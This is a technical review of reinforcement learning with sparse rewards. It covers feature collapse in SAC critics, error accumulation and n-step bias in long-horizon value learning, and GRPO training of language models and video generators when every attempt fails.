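The argument about zeros applies less directly to SAC, because its critics' targets contain an entropy bonus even before the first reward. If the actor is equally random everywhere, these targets converge to the same constant for all states. Each of SAC's two critics has only one output, so its final layer can represent that constant with a single bias term. SAC's features therefore don't have to shrink to zero, but the targets do nothing to preserve the differences between states.

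### What later work has revised

More recent studies treat feature collapse as one symptom among several. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists dead units, growing weights and falling feature rank as distinct mechanisms that don't always occur together. It also describes primacy bias, identified by Nikishin and colleagues in 2022, in which the network overfits to the agent's earliest transitions. This happens because the replay buffer fills gradually, so the agent trains on those transitions far more often than on later ones.

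If SAC draws 256 transitions at random from everything stored so far after each step, it draws a transition from step $t$ about $256\ln(T/t)$ times by step $T$. By step 100,000, it has drawn a transition from step 1,000 about 1,180 times, and one from step 90,000 only about 27 times. In a sparse task, the early transitions, which it draws most often, are the ones without a reward.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) is the most direct study of this problem in SAC. To measure plasticity, they added random offsets to a network's own predictions at intervals during training and measured the fraction of the resulting error that a fixed amount of training could remove. They did this on three simulated walking and running tasks with varying amounts of noise in the agent's observations and actions. Plasticity fell most early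 in training, which fits the older finding from 1D-Toy that early updates matter most.

Reinitialising the actor and critics every 200,000 steps while keeping the replay buffer was the best remedy under noisy observations. These resets improved results on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise. This suggests that the timing of a reset would matter on a sparse task, because the new networks have only zero rewards to fit unless the buffer already contains a success. Bordne and Biedenkapp's tasks don't test this, because they give frequent rewards. In their hardest settings, the main problem was unstable value estimates, whose cause resets don't address.

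The idea that agents need high-rank features has less support outside sparse tasks. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained unusually wide SAC critics with up to 16 updates per step. In HalfCheetah with its normal, frequent rewards, more than three quarters of the critic's units became inactive and the rank of its features dropped, but the agent's return kept rising through 60,000 steps. Regular resets raised the return further in all six paired runs, so the collapse did some harm.

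Inactive units also failed to predict which runs would break down in two other tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.38 and 0.37, compared with 0.78 and 0.98 for early growth in the size of the value estimates. Runaway values and lost capacity are separate problems, although they often appear together.

These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. Lyle and colleagues count patterns above a fixed strength, so their measure falls when features fade to nothing. Bu and colleagues use a measure that depends only on the patterns' relative strengths. A critic can score low on it and still have a few strong features, which may be enough for it to keep improving when rewards are frequent. Without any reward, training does nothing to preserve even those features.

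Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, has become a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Bu and colleagues' comparison on a walking task, 17 of 32 ordinary critics diverged and none of the normalised ones did, but among the pairs where neither diverged, normalisation cut the median return from 252 to 85. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that combining it with resets worked worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) reports that a normalised network still lost plasticity in all ten runs on a long sequence of image-recognition tasks. Centring removed the loss of plasticity there but only reduced it on another sequence.

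Theorists are also starting to study problems other than loss of rank. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes of plasticity loss in reinforcement learning and focuses on the less studied one, a gradual weakening of the gradients. It proposes countering this with Sample Weight Decay, a method that can be added to different algorithms.

The closest evidence for SAC with a truly sparse reward comes from Farrahi and Mahmood's simulated arm, which often got stuck against a joint limit, much like the drifted actor in 1D-Toy. When the arm was not regularly returned to its starting position, it visited a much narrower range of states during the first 200,000 steps. Normalising the critic's layers recovered the lost performance, as did their rule for adjusting the temperature. Since the arm had trouble reaching goals in the first place, these remedies may have worked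 by improving its exploration, its use of the rewards it found, or both.

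## Why value estimates go wrong over long horizons

Even when an agent has found the reward and its networks can still learn, the critic has to carry the reward's value back to the decisions that led to it. Researchers study this step separately using offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains only on a fixed dataset. If the dataset already covers the task well, poor exploration can't explain a failure. Delay did no harm in Vastola and Rajan's model, which has no bootstrapped critic, so bootstrapping is a likely cause of errors over long horizons.

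### How small the signal becomes

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 has a value of 0.13 to an agent 200 steps away and 0.007 to one 500 steps away. The agent chooses between actions by comparing their values, and the differences are even smaller. Wasting one step when the reward is $N$ steps away lowers the value by $\gamma^N(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.0013 at 200 steps and 0.00007 at 500.

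A discount factor $\gamma$ closer to 1 preserves more of a distant reward's value, but a wasted step then loses a smaller fraction of that value. For a reward of 1 that is $N$ steps away, wasting one step lowers the value by at most about $1/(eN)$, which occurs when $\gamma = N/(N+1)$. At 500 steps, this maximum is about 0.0007. The critic can correctly rank an action that wastes a step below one that doesn't only if its errors are smaller than this difference, or nearly the same for both actions.

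If the reward is −1 per step until the goal, as in Yuan and Xie's lock, a discount of 0.99 makes values far from the goal level off near −100. At $N$ steps from the goal, moving one step closer raises the value by about $0.99^N$, which is about 0.007 at 500 steps.

Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, show that even a little noise can hide such small improvements. They took five expert routes through a large maze and calculated the value at each point from the sparse reward, adding a random error proportional to the value at every backup. The true value never falls along an optimal route, so they counted how often the noisy estimate fell when the agent moved a step closer to the goal. It fell often even with little noise, and more often on longer routes. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.05% were enough to make the estimates erratic far from the goal.

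The arithmetic above suggests why, if the reward was −1 per step. An error of 0.05% on a value near −100 is 0.05, about eight times the value gained by moving one step closer to the goal from 500 steps away. An agent that follows such estimates can get stuck wherever they peak. But Venugopal and colleagues added this noise artificially rather than measuring it in a trained critic. A real network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, so it would rank those states wrongly less often.

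### How small errors add up

Errors at individual steps also accumulate. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive a simple law for this. Suppose a fixed policy takes the agent through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_H$. Let $Q_t$ be the critic's estimate at step $t$ and $Q^\pi_t$ the true value, and define

$$e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}, \qquad \epsilon_t = Q_t - Q^\pi_t$$

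The first quantity, the Bellman residual, is the mismatch between an estimate and the reward plus the next estimate. TD learning tries to reduce it. The second is the actual error in the value, which the learner can't observe. Since the true values satisfy $Q^\pi_t = r_t + Q^\pi_{t+1}$, subtracting one equation from the other gives $e_t = \epsilon_t - \epsilon_{t+1}$. If the value at the end is known exactly, adding up these differences leaves

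$$\epsilon_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} e_\tau$$

The error at any state is therefore exactly the sum of all the later residuals, for any critic at any point in training. How large that sum becomes depends on whether the residuals cancel. If they are random, average zero and have little correlation with each other, their variances add, and the typical error at the start is

$$\text{RMSE}(\epsilon_0) \approx \sqrt{H\,L_{\text{TD}}}$$

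where $L_{\text{TD}}$ is the TD loss, the average squared residual. With a loss of 0.01, each estimate typically disagrees with the next by 0.1. Over 400 steps, the error at the start is $\sqrt{400\times0.01} = 2$. If the task pays a single reward of 1 at the end and there is no discounting, that is twice the entire reward. A low TD loss is therefore weak evidence that the early values are accurate.

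Discounting limits the accumulation, because each later residual then counts for less. With residuals of variance $\sigma^2$ that are uncorrelated,

$$\text{Var}(\epsilon_t) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\gamma^{2(H-t)}}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With a discount of 0.99 and the same loss of 0.01, the error can't exceed about 0.71 however long the task is. But discounting also shrinks the reward, which is worth only 0.018 at 400 steps, so the error goes from twice the size of the reward to about 40 times its size. In practice, the residuals would probably shrink along with the values, but they would have to be about 20 times smaller to restore the original ratio.

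The square-root growth also depends on the residuals being random. Xu and colleagues note that negatively correlated residuals would accumulate more slowly, and that a table of values trained to convergence would have no residuals. Residuals that all have the same sign accumulate faster, in proportion to the horizon. In the example above, a constant residual of 0.1 would produce an error of 40 instead of 2.

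Q-learning's errors tend to have the same sign because it bootstraps from the action with the highest estimate, which is often an action the critic has overestimated. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) reports an extreme case in a maze where every reward was −1 or 0, so no true value could be positive. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step TD learning, the average estimate eventually exceeded 900, so the random-error law underestimates the error in runs like these.

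Accumulated error affects the agent's choices only when it differs between actions. If two actions soon lead to the same state, their value estimates share most of the error, and the shared part cancels when the agent compares them. The error does the most harm when the actions take the agent along different routes.

### A combination lock with the exploration removed

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the horizon on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The dataset covered both buttons evenly in every state, so the learner didn't have to explore. Every press gave a reward of −1 until the lock opened, with no discounting to shrink the signal.

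One experiment compared two versions of DQN on simulated locks that require a sequence of button presses. The one-step version bootstrapped after every press, while the other added up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping. On the longest lock, this reduced the number of estimates that value had to pass through to reach the start from 4,096 to 64. The success rate of the one-step version fell faster as the locks grew longer. Its Q-values were also much further from the true ones, although the two versions had similar TD losses, and its errors increased with distance from the end of the sequence. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

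The comparison has a possible flaw. In the data for the 64-step version, each run of 64 presses was either all correct or all wrong. The target for a wrong press therefore apparently reflects 63 more wrong presses, which makes the mistake look worse than it is and easier to avoid. Longer returns still had an advantage when Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with data in which every press after the first was correct. When they lengthened the lock from 512 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's error grew by three orders of magnitude, while the 64-step learner avoided this growth.

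That increase is far larger than the error law predicts. An eightfold increase in length should multiply the error by about 2.8 if the loss stays the same, or by 8 if the residuals all have the same sign. One reason may be that value had barely had time to propagate back to the start. A target network that moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update lags it by about 200 updates. If each bootstrap carries value back one state, value needs about 820,000 updates to cross 4,096 states, and Xu and colleagues trained for a million. With 64-step returns, it needs only about 13,000. But Park and colleagues still found large errors after five million updates, so slow propagation is probably not the only cause.

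Both versions had the same delay between the first press and the reward, but they differed in how many estimates the value had to pass through. This suggests that repeated bootstrapping caused the problem.

### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues then used four simulated robot tasks to test whether more data could overcome the problem. In one, an arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, the arm solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also changes the buttons next to it. In the fourth, a humanoid robot finds its way through a giant maze. Each task has five test goals, and the agent receives a reward only for reaching the goal.

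Scripted controllers moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places to generate up to a billion transitions per task, a thousand times as many as usual in this field. The learners received exact positions instead of camera images, and the researchers removed some test goals that would have required generalisation beyond the data. They also checked that the standard methods scaled well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts.

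The method most similar to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) in these tests was SAC+BC, which adds behavioural cloning (BC), or imitation, by penalising the actor for departing from the actions in the dataset. Its critic's target contains no entropy bonus, so the bonus could not have distorted the values. Park and colleagues also used a discount of 0.999 and a loss function that is more sensitive to small differences between low values. SAC+BC still failed completely on the cubes. On the 20-button puzzle, it succeeded 17% of the time with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. It had learned to reach one of the five goals fairly reliably but never reached the other four.

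The other standard methods had similar trouble. Implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating actions outside the dataset, scored 0% on the cubes, 19% on the smaller puzzle and 12% on the larger one. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which doesn't use TD learning, had the same scores on these three tasks. In the maze it averaged 76% with 100 million transitions, compared with 36% for SAC+BC, although its results varied widely between runs. Avoiding bootstrapping may have helped in the maze, but it wasn't enough on the other three tasks.

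Park and colleagues tried nine changes to SAC+BC that did not shorten its horizon. They enlarged the networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. They also tried transformers, more flexible policies, ten critics instead of two, and training for five times as long. Some changes helped, especially in the maze, but none was generally as effective as shortening the horizon. The table gives success rates in percent for methods that shorten the horizon and for their ordinary counterparts. The maze results are for 100 million transitions and the rest are for a billion.

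| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Imitation with subgoals | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |

The n-step version summed 25 rewards on the puzzles and 50 on the other tasks before bootstrapping. It used the same networks as ordinary SAC+BC, with the strength of the imitation penalty tuned separately. Comparing these two versions isolates the effect of the horizon better than comparing two cubes with eight, because extra cubes also increase the number of possible arrangements. Longer returns raised the success rate substantially on three of the four tasks, but only with enough data. With a million transitions, the n-step version never solved the 20-button puzzle.

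### Choosing actions for distant goals

Longer returns didn't help with the eight cubes, where even imitation without subgoals failed. Park and colleagues attribute this to a separate difficulty in the policy, which has to represent the best action for every combination of state and goal, even with perfect value estimates. The best action for a nearby goal may simply be to move the gripper towards a cube, but for a distant goal the first movement can depend on the whole layout of the task.

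A hierarchical policy splits this problem in two. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal that the agent could reach in, say, 50 steps, and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. Neither has to connect the current movement directly with the final goal. In the imitation experiment, adding subgoals raised success with the cubes from 0% to 27% without any value learning. On the 20-button puzzle, adding subgoals raised success only to 5%, whereas longer returns raised success from 16% to 71%. Subgoals and longer returns seem to address different problems.

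Park and colleagues propose SHARSA, which combines a two-level policy with a critic trained on n-step returns. The high-level policy imitates the data and generates 32 possible subgoals. The critic selects the best one, and the low-level policy imitates actions that lead to it. The critic learns through SARSA, a simpler method that estimates how well the behaviour in the dataset would do from each subgoal, without searching for the best next action.

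SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks, but SAC+BC with n-step returns did much better in the maze. SHARSA's success rate with the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million transitions to a billion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that more data doesn't always improve performance, and that two levels of hierarchy reduce the accumulation of error without eliminating it.

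### Why longer returns introduce their own bias

Adding up more observed rewards means fewer bootstraps and so less accumulated error, but those rewards depend on what the agent did at the time. Suppose an agent once made an excellent first move and then blundered. An n-step return that includes the blunder makes the first move look bad, even if the current policy would never make the same mistake.

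The advantage of an action, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better or worse it is than what the policy would normally do. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the gap between the n-step target and the true value is the total advantage of the later recorded actions,

$$A^\pi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + A^\pi(s_{t+2},a_{t+2}) + \dots + A^\pi(s_{t+n-1},a_{t+n-1}),$$

together with any error in the estimate at the end. The first action doesn't appear in the sum because it is the one the target is meant to evaluate. If the policy is nearly optimal, almost every recorded action is either as good or worse, so the terms are zero or negative and more data won't average them out.

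Xu and colleagues combine this bias with the accumulated residuals in one approximate formula:

$$\text{RMSE}(\epsilon_0)^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}L_{\text{TD}}^{(n)} + \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^2 H^2\bar A^2$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the recorded actions. The earlier example had 400 steps and a loss of 0.01, and we assume the loss is the same for longer returns. If $\bar A = -0.001$, 64-step returns reduce the error from 2 to about 0.47. If $\bar A = -0.01$, they increase it to about 3.9. The best return length therefore depends on the quality of the data, which can vary within one dataset.

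Even occasional mistakes in the data can badly bias multi-step value targets. On the combination lock, Xu and colleagues replaced a small fraction of the later presses in their dataset with wrong ones. At the lowest corruption level, 0.2% of presses, 88% of the 64-press runs still had no mistakes. But one wrong press halfway along a 4,096-state lock loses about 2,000 steps of progress, so with 12% of the runs affected, the average target there is about 250 steps too pessimistic. The 64-step learner's errors grew sharply with any corruption, while the one-step learner was unaffected.

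Venugopal and colleagues found a similar pattern on a 16-button puzzle. When trained on reasonably good data, an offline Q-learning method succeeded 26% of the time with one-step targets and 46% with n-step targets. When trained on much noisier data, it succeeded 29% of the time with one-step targets and 0% with n-step targets.

The bias matters for SAC because its replay buffer contains actions from older and often worse versions of the actor. On a sparse task, most of the buffer may come from before the agent learned where the reward was. Importance sampling can correct for the mismatch by weighting recorded actions according to how likely the current policy is to choose them. But the weights become very noisy over long sequences, and some newer types of policy generate actions without an easy way to calculate their probabilities. Several recent methods try to use long sequences without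 calculating these probabilities.

### Long sequences as limits on the estimates

Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and use longer sequences only to check it. Their method, Long-Horizon Q-Learning (LQL), builds on an older idea called optimality tightening. It relies on the fact that acting optimally from now on can't be worse, on average, than repeating some recorded actions and acting optimally afterwards. If $G_{i:j}$ is the discounted sum of the rewards recorded from step $i$ up to step $j$, and $a^*$ is the action the current policy would choose, then for a later step $j$ the estimates should satisfy

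$$Q(s_i,a_i) \ge G_{i:j} + \gamma^{j-i}Q(s_j,a_j^*)$$

$$Q(s_i,a_i^*) \ge G_{i:j} + \gamma^{j-i}Q(s_j,a_j)$$

Training raises the earlier estimate when the first inequality fails and lowers the later one when the second fails. The penalty is the square of the violation. A blunder in the recorded sequence usually makes the right-hand side of the first inequality smaller, so the inequality holds and there is no penalty, whereas an ordinary n-step target would have lowered the estimate.

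One test used a single-goal version of the giant humanoid maze, where routes can take thousands of steps. The agents trained on 100 million recorded transitions, then continued training in the maze. Agents using one-step TD learning never reached any of the five goals. Those using four-step returns succeeded 38.4% of the time, but those using 64-step returns succeeded only 6.1% of the time. LQL, using 64-step sequences, succeeded 75.7% of the time. Its value estimates also stayed within the possible range, unlike those of the one-step learner.

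These results seem to contradict Park and colleagues, who reached 91% in the same maze with 50-step returns. One likely reason is that the two groups chose training goals differently. For half of their critic's training examples, Park and colleagues used a goal that the robot later reached in that recording, so the recorded actions were often useful for reaching it. Abraham and colleagues trained for one fixed goal at a time on recordings of the robot walking to random places, so most of its actions would have been poor for that goal. The experiments also used different discounts, loss functions and batch sizes. The batch size may have hurt one-step learning in particular, since Abraham and colleagues used 8,192 transitions per batch in this test and found elsewhere that larger batches often made TD learning worse.

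LQL also helped an agent with an actor based on SAC, which had no separate offline phase and drew half of each training batch from recorded data and half from its own experience. Across five groups of navigation and manipulation tasks, this agent averaged 22.8% with one-step targets, 23.5% with eight-step targets and 44.5% with LQL. On two tasks with human demonstrations, it did almost as well with eight-step targets (87.5%) as with LQL (88.2%). This fits the bias explanation, because the people in the recordings were at least trying to complete the task. With two other types of actor, however, LQL did clearly better than eight-step targets on the same demonstrations. LQL made each training update about 5% slower on average across the types of actor.

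The inequalities hold only on average, which is a weakness in unpredictable environments. If a poor action once led to success through luck, the recording can push the action's estimated value too high. Abraham and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the robots' actions, and LQL still did at least as well as one-step learning.

### Following only the good actions

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), the method Xu and colleagues propose, decides at each step whether to keep following the recording. It samples $N$ actions from a policy that imitates the dataset and compares their estimated values with that of the recorded action. A gate $c$ is 1 if the recorded action is at least as good as the best sample, and 0 otherwise. The target is

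$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma c_{t+1}\big[Y_{t+1} - Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

If the gate is closed, the target is an ordinary one-step target. If it is open, the target also includes what the rest of the recording adds to the critic's estimate. With every gate open, the formula gives an uncorrected multi-step return. On the corrupted combination locks, HQL had smaller errors than both the one-step and 64-step learners at every length.

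On six groups of robot tasks, HQL succeeded 74% of the time after offline training and practice, compared with 49% for the best ordinary TD method, which used eight-step returns. An otherwise identical learner with every gate open did worst on average, so choosing which actions to follow mattered.

It is less clear that HQL works by shortening the horizon. In the robot tasks, 77% of its targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six of the 16 available. The average was about 1.3 steps, which would reduce the accumulated error by only about 12% under the error law. Xu and colleagues conclude that HQL helps by choosing which targets to extend, not by extending them far. But the gate depends on the critic's estimates, so a critic that overrates a bad action may also follow it.

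### Treating several actions as one decision

Action chunking removes the bias in a different way. The critic evaluates a whole sequence of actions, $Q(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+L-1})$, instead of only the first. The recorded rewards then come from exactly the actions the critic evaluates, so a later mistake lowers the value of the sequence that contains it rather than the value of the first action alone. Chunks of eight actions also reduce a 1,000-step task to 125 decisions.

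Choosing actions in chunks means the agent has to choose many more numbers at each decision. A chunk of eight actions contains 40 numbers for a robot arm with five controls and 168 for a humanoid with 21. A small random sample of chunks is unlikely to include a good one for the humanoid. The agent also carries out the entire chunk without reacting to what happens in the meantime, which is risky for a robot that has to keep its balance.

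Xu and colleagues compared Q-chunking, an existing method of this kind, with LQL and HQL. The table shows success rates after practice, in percent. The dataset for the giant maze had only four million transitions.

| Method | Use of the recorded actions | Average of six task groups | Giant humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-chunking | Evaluates eight at a time as one decision | 45 | 0 |
| LQL | Limits the one-step estimates | 62 | 26 |
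| HQL | Follows them while the critic rates them highly | 74 | 28 |
| Chunked HQL | Does the same with whole chunks | 81 | 29 |

Q-chunking solved the two-cube task every time but never succeeded in either of the two humanoid mazes, as the size of its action space would suggest. In the giant maze, LQL, HQL and chunked HQL scored almost the same, all far below the 75.7% that LQL reached with 25 times as much data and longer sequences. Even with a better training target, these methods evidently still need data that cover the maze.

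Chunked HQL also did well on eight manipulation tasks with limits of 1,000 to 5,000 steps. It averaged 82%, compared with 53% for uncorrected 100-step returns and 46% for uncorrected 200-step returns. The 200-step returns did worse than the 100-step returns on seven of the eight tasks, as expected from the bias formula when data is imperfect. Xu and colleagues ran each method only once per task, so the individual scores are uncertain.

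### Making the reward less sparse

Venugopal and colleagues change the reward rather than the TD target, so that the critic no longer has to propagate all the information back from the goal. Their method, Occupancy Reward Shaping, first trains a generative model to predict which states are likely to follow an action under the behaviour in the dataset. It then gives a higher reward to actions whose predicted future states are closer to the goal in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The agent then trains on these rewards with an ordinary offline method.

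They prove that the new reward leaves the best policy unchanged, under assumptions about the dynamics, the reachability of goals and the coverage of the data. In the earlier noise test, reversals in the value estimates became about ten times rarer at low noise levels. The new reward raised average success across 13 offline tasks from 20.0% with the sparse reward to 44.2%, and success in a giant maze for a four-legged robot from 0% to 56%. A simpler reward based on straight-line distance to the goal did worse than the sparse reward, so having a reward at every step was not enough to improve results.

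The method still uses a model-free learner to choose actions, but its reward comes from a model that predicts future states, so the whole system is not strictly model-free. It is also less useful when only a few action sequences lead to success. On the 20-button and 24-button puzzles it reached only about 20%. Venugopal and colleagues expect the same difficulty on a large combination lock, where the predicted future is far from the goal in almost every state, so the new reward offers little guidance.

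## Policy-gradient training when every attempt fails

Unlike Q-learning and Soft Actor-Critic, most policy-gradient methods are on-policy, so they can't reuse old experience. Developers now use them to train language models, video generators and robots, often with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every attempt fails, the most popular of these methods has nothing to learn from.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

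A policy-gradient method makes the actions in an attempt more or less likely depending on how the attempt turned out:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. $A_t$ estimates the action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour, and PPO uses a critic to calculate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, has no critic. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

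$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient. The same happens if all eight succeed.

Scoring failure as −1 and success as 0 wouldn't help GRPO, because it subtracts the mean reward, which removes any constant. A constant penalty did help the Q-learner on Yuan and Xie's lock by lowering its estimates for actions it had tried, but GRPO keeps no such estimates. The advantage of having no critic is that GRPO avoids the feature collapse that training on zeros can cause in value networks.

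If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, this probability is 83% for a success rate of 20%, 7.7% for a rate of 1%, and about 0.8% for a rate of 0.1%. If a training step uses 16 tasks with eight attempts each, 28% of steps would contain no success at a success rate of 1%, and 88% would contain none at 0.1%. Larger groups make a success more likely but require much more sampling. At a success rate of 0.1%, an even chance of at least one success takes 693 attempts per task.

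Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, counted such groups in the first step of training a small language model. All eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The untrained model's success rates were 7.6% and 4.4%, for which the formula predicts about 8.5 and 11 failed groups. The excess on WebShop could be chance, but it is also what we'd expect if the successes were concentrated on the easier tasks. An average success rate can therefore make a task set look more learnable than it is. (These groups were not completely silent, because the software also deducted 0.1 for invalid actions.)

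### Video puzzles, software bugs and a peg

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video generator to solve puzzles by drawing the solution frame by frame. They first trained it to imitate solution videos, then applied a version of GRPO with 16 attempts per group. When they rewarded only complete success, the success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, where coloured paths must link pairs of endpoints without overlapping, the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

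If every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about a third of the groups would have contained at least one success. The lack of progress suggests that a few easy puzzles accounted for most of the successes, though the researchers don't report this. They then gave partial credit for keeping the endpoints in place, connecting cells of the same colour, drawing valid paths and filling the grid. This raised the success rate on FlowFree to 7.9%, whereas five more rounds of imitation left it at 2.5%. On mazes, the success rate with partial credit was 72.2%, no better than with the binary reward, so partial credit helped mainly where success was rare.

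Partial credit was less useful in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model to fix about 280 real bugs from the SWE-bench collection. The model issued commands in a sealed copy of the software, and the initial reward depended on whether the project's tests passed. Within about 30 steps the policy became almost deterministic, and its outputs shrank to around four tokens. Verma describes this as a retreat from a task the model couldn't win. But a group of attempts that all earn the same reward can't favour short outputs, and this run had no entropy term or penalty for drifting from the original model. The push towards short outputs therefore presumably came from the few groups whose attempts earned different rewards.

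In the sixth version of the experiment, training was stable for 146 steps but the model learned nothing useful. Its average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. By this version, the reward included credit for things like the number of commands and the presence of edits. Attempts differed in how much of this credit they earned, which gave GRPO a gradient, but one that encouraged activity rather than bug fixes. Every component of the FlowFree reward was a requirement of a solved puzzle, whereas a model can run many commands without getting any closer to fixing a bug. Verma also blames the model's limited capacity and the small number of bugs, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

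Attempts can also be uninformative when they all earn the same nonzero return. In *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima*, Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated arm to pick up a peg and insert it into a hole. The arm earned rewards for each stage, so it learned to reach, grasp and lift, but then every attempt ended in the same partial solution. The critic learned to predict that common return, so the advantages shrank to noise around zero. The policy also became less random, which made an accidental insertion even less likely. Across five random seeds, PPO's insertion reward stayed at zero throughout training.

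Their remedy trains a critic on actions as well as states. At each step, it compares the action the arm took with 32 alternatives from the same state and adds the difference to PPO's advantage. They also set a minimum level of randomness. The method left the plateau after about 650 training iterations and reached 95% of the maximum return. PPO with the same minimum either stalled or succeeded only much later, so extra randomness alone wasn't enough. But if every action led to the same return, an accurate critic would rate them all equally, so either the critic learned from small differences between attempts or its errors supplied useful variety.

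### How pretraining gets learning started

If a language model chose tokens at random, the number of attempts it needed would grow exponentially with the length of the solution, as in a combination lock with tens of thousands of buttons. Pretraining on human text makes sensible next steps likely from the start. Suppose a problem takes ten correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right half the time solves it once in 1,024 attempts on average, while a model that gets each one right 80% of the time solves it in about 11% of attempts. GRPO with groups of eight would train the first model very slowly and the second quickly.

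In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh tested how much training depends on the model's initial success rate. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a written description of a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four training methods they tried solved the task. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model never succeeded, even after training with each of the four methods. Picking a branch at random and copying it correctly would have worked one time in ten, so bad luck alone does not explain the failure.

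Adding easier graphs to the training set solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model also learned the ten-branch task. A model trained only on the five-branch graphs solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones.

An easier task helps if the procedure that solves it also works on the harder one, which wasn't true of the other easy graphs. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

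### New abilities or better odds

Many researchers doubt that this kind of training can create new abilities, because it reinforces successes the model already produces. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning made the first attempt more likely to be correct, but the original model did better once $k$ reached the hundreds. On two mathematics tests, with up to 1,024 attempts, at most 1% of problems were solved only by the trained model.

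Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, extended the comparison to 20 models that could reason at length before reinforcement learning. He divided each improvement into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, minus losses in the other direction, was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

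Most apparent new abilities disappeared on closer inspection. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and just five still counted as new abilities after more attempts and a reading of the answers. In one group of 121, the original model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. The method can miss real new abilities, because it doesn't count a problem as unsolved if the original model ran out of tokens on any attempt.

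Reinforcement learning also seems to change relatively few decisions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model write solutions to competition problems, and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement from training (the trained model scored 19.3%). Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement by itself. Using the untrained model's own top choice wherever the models differed recovered much less than using the trained model's, so training had done more than make the model commit to its existing preferences.

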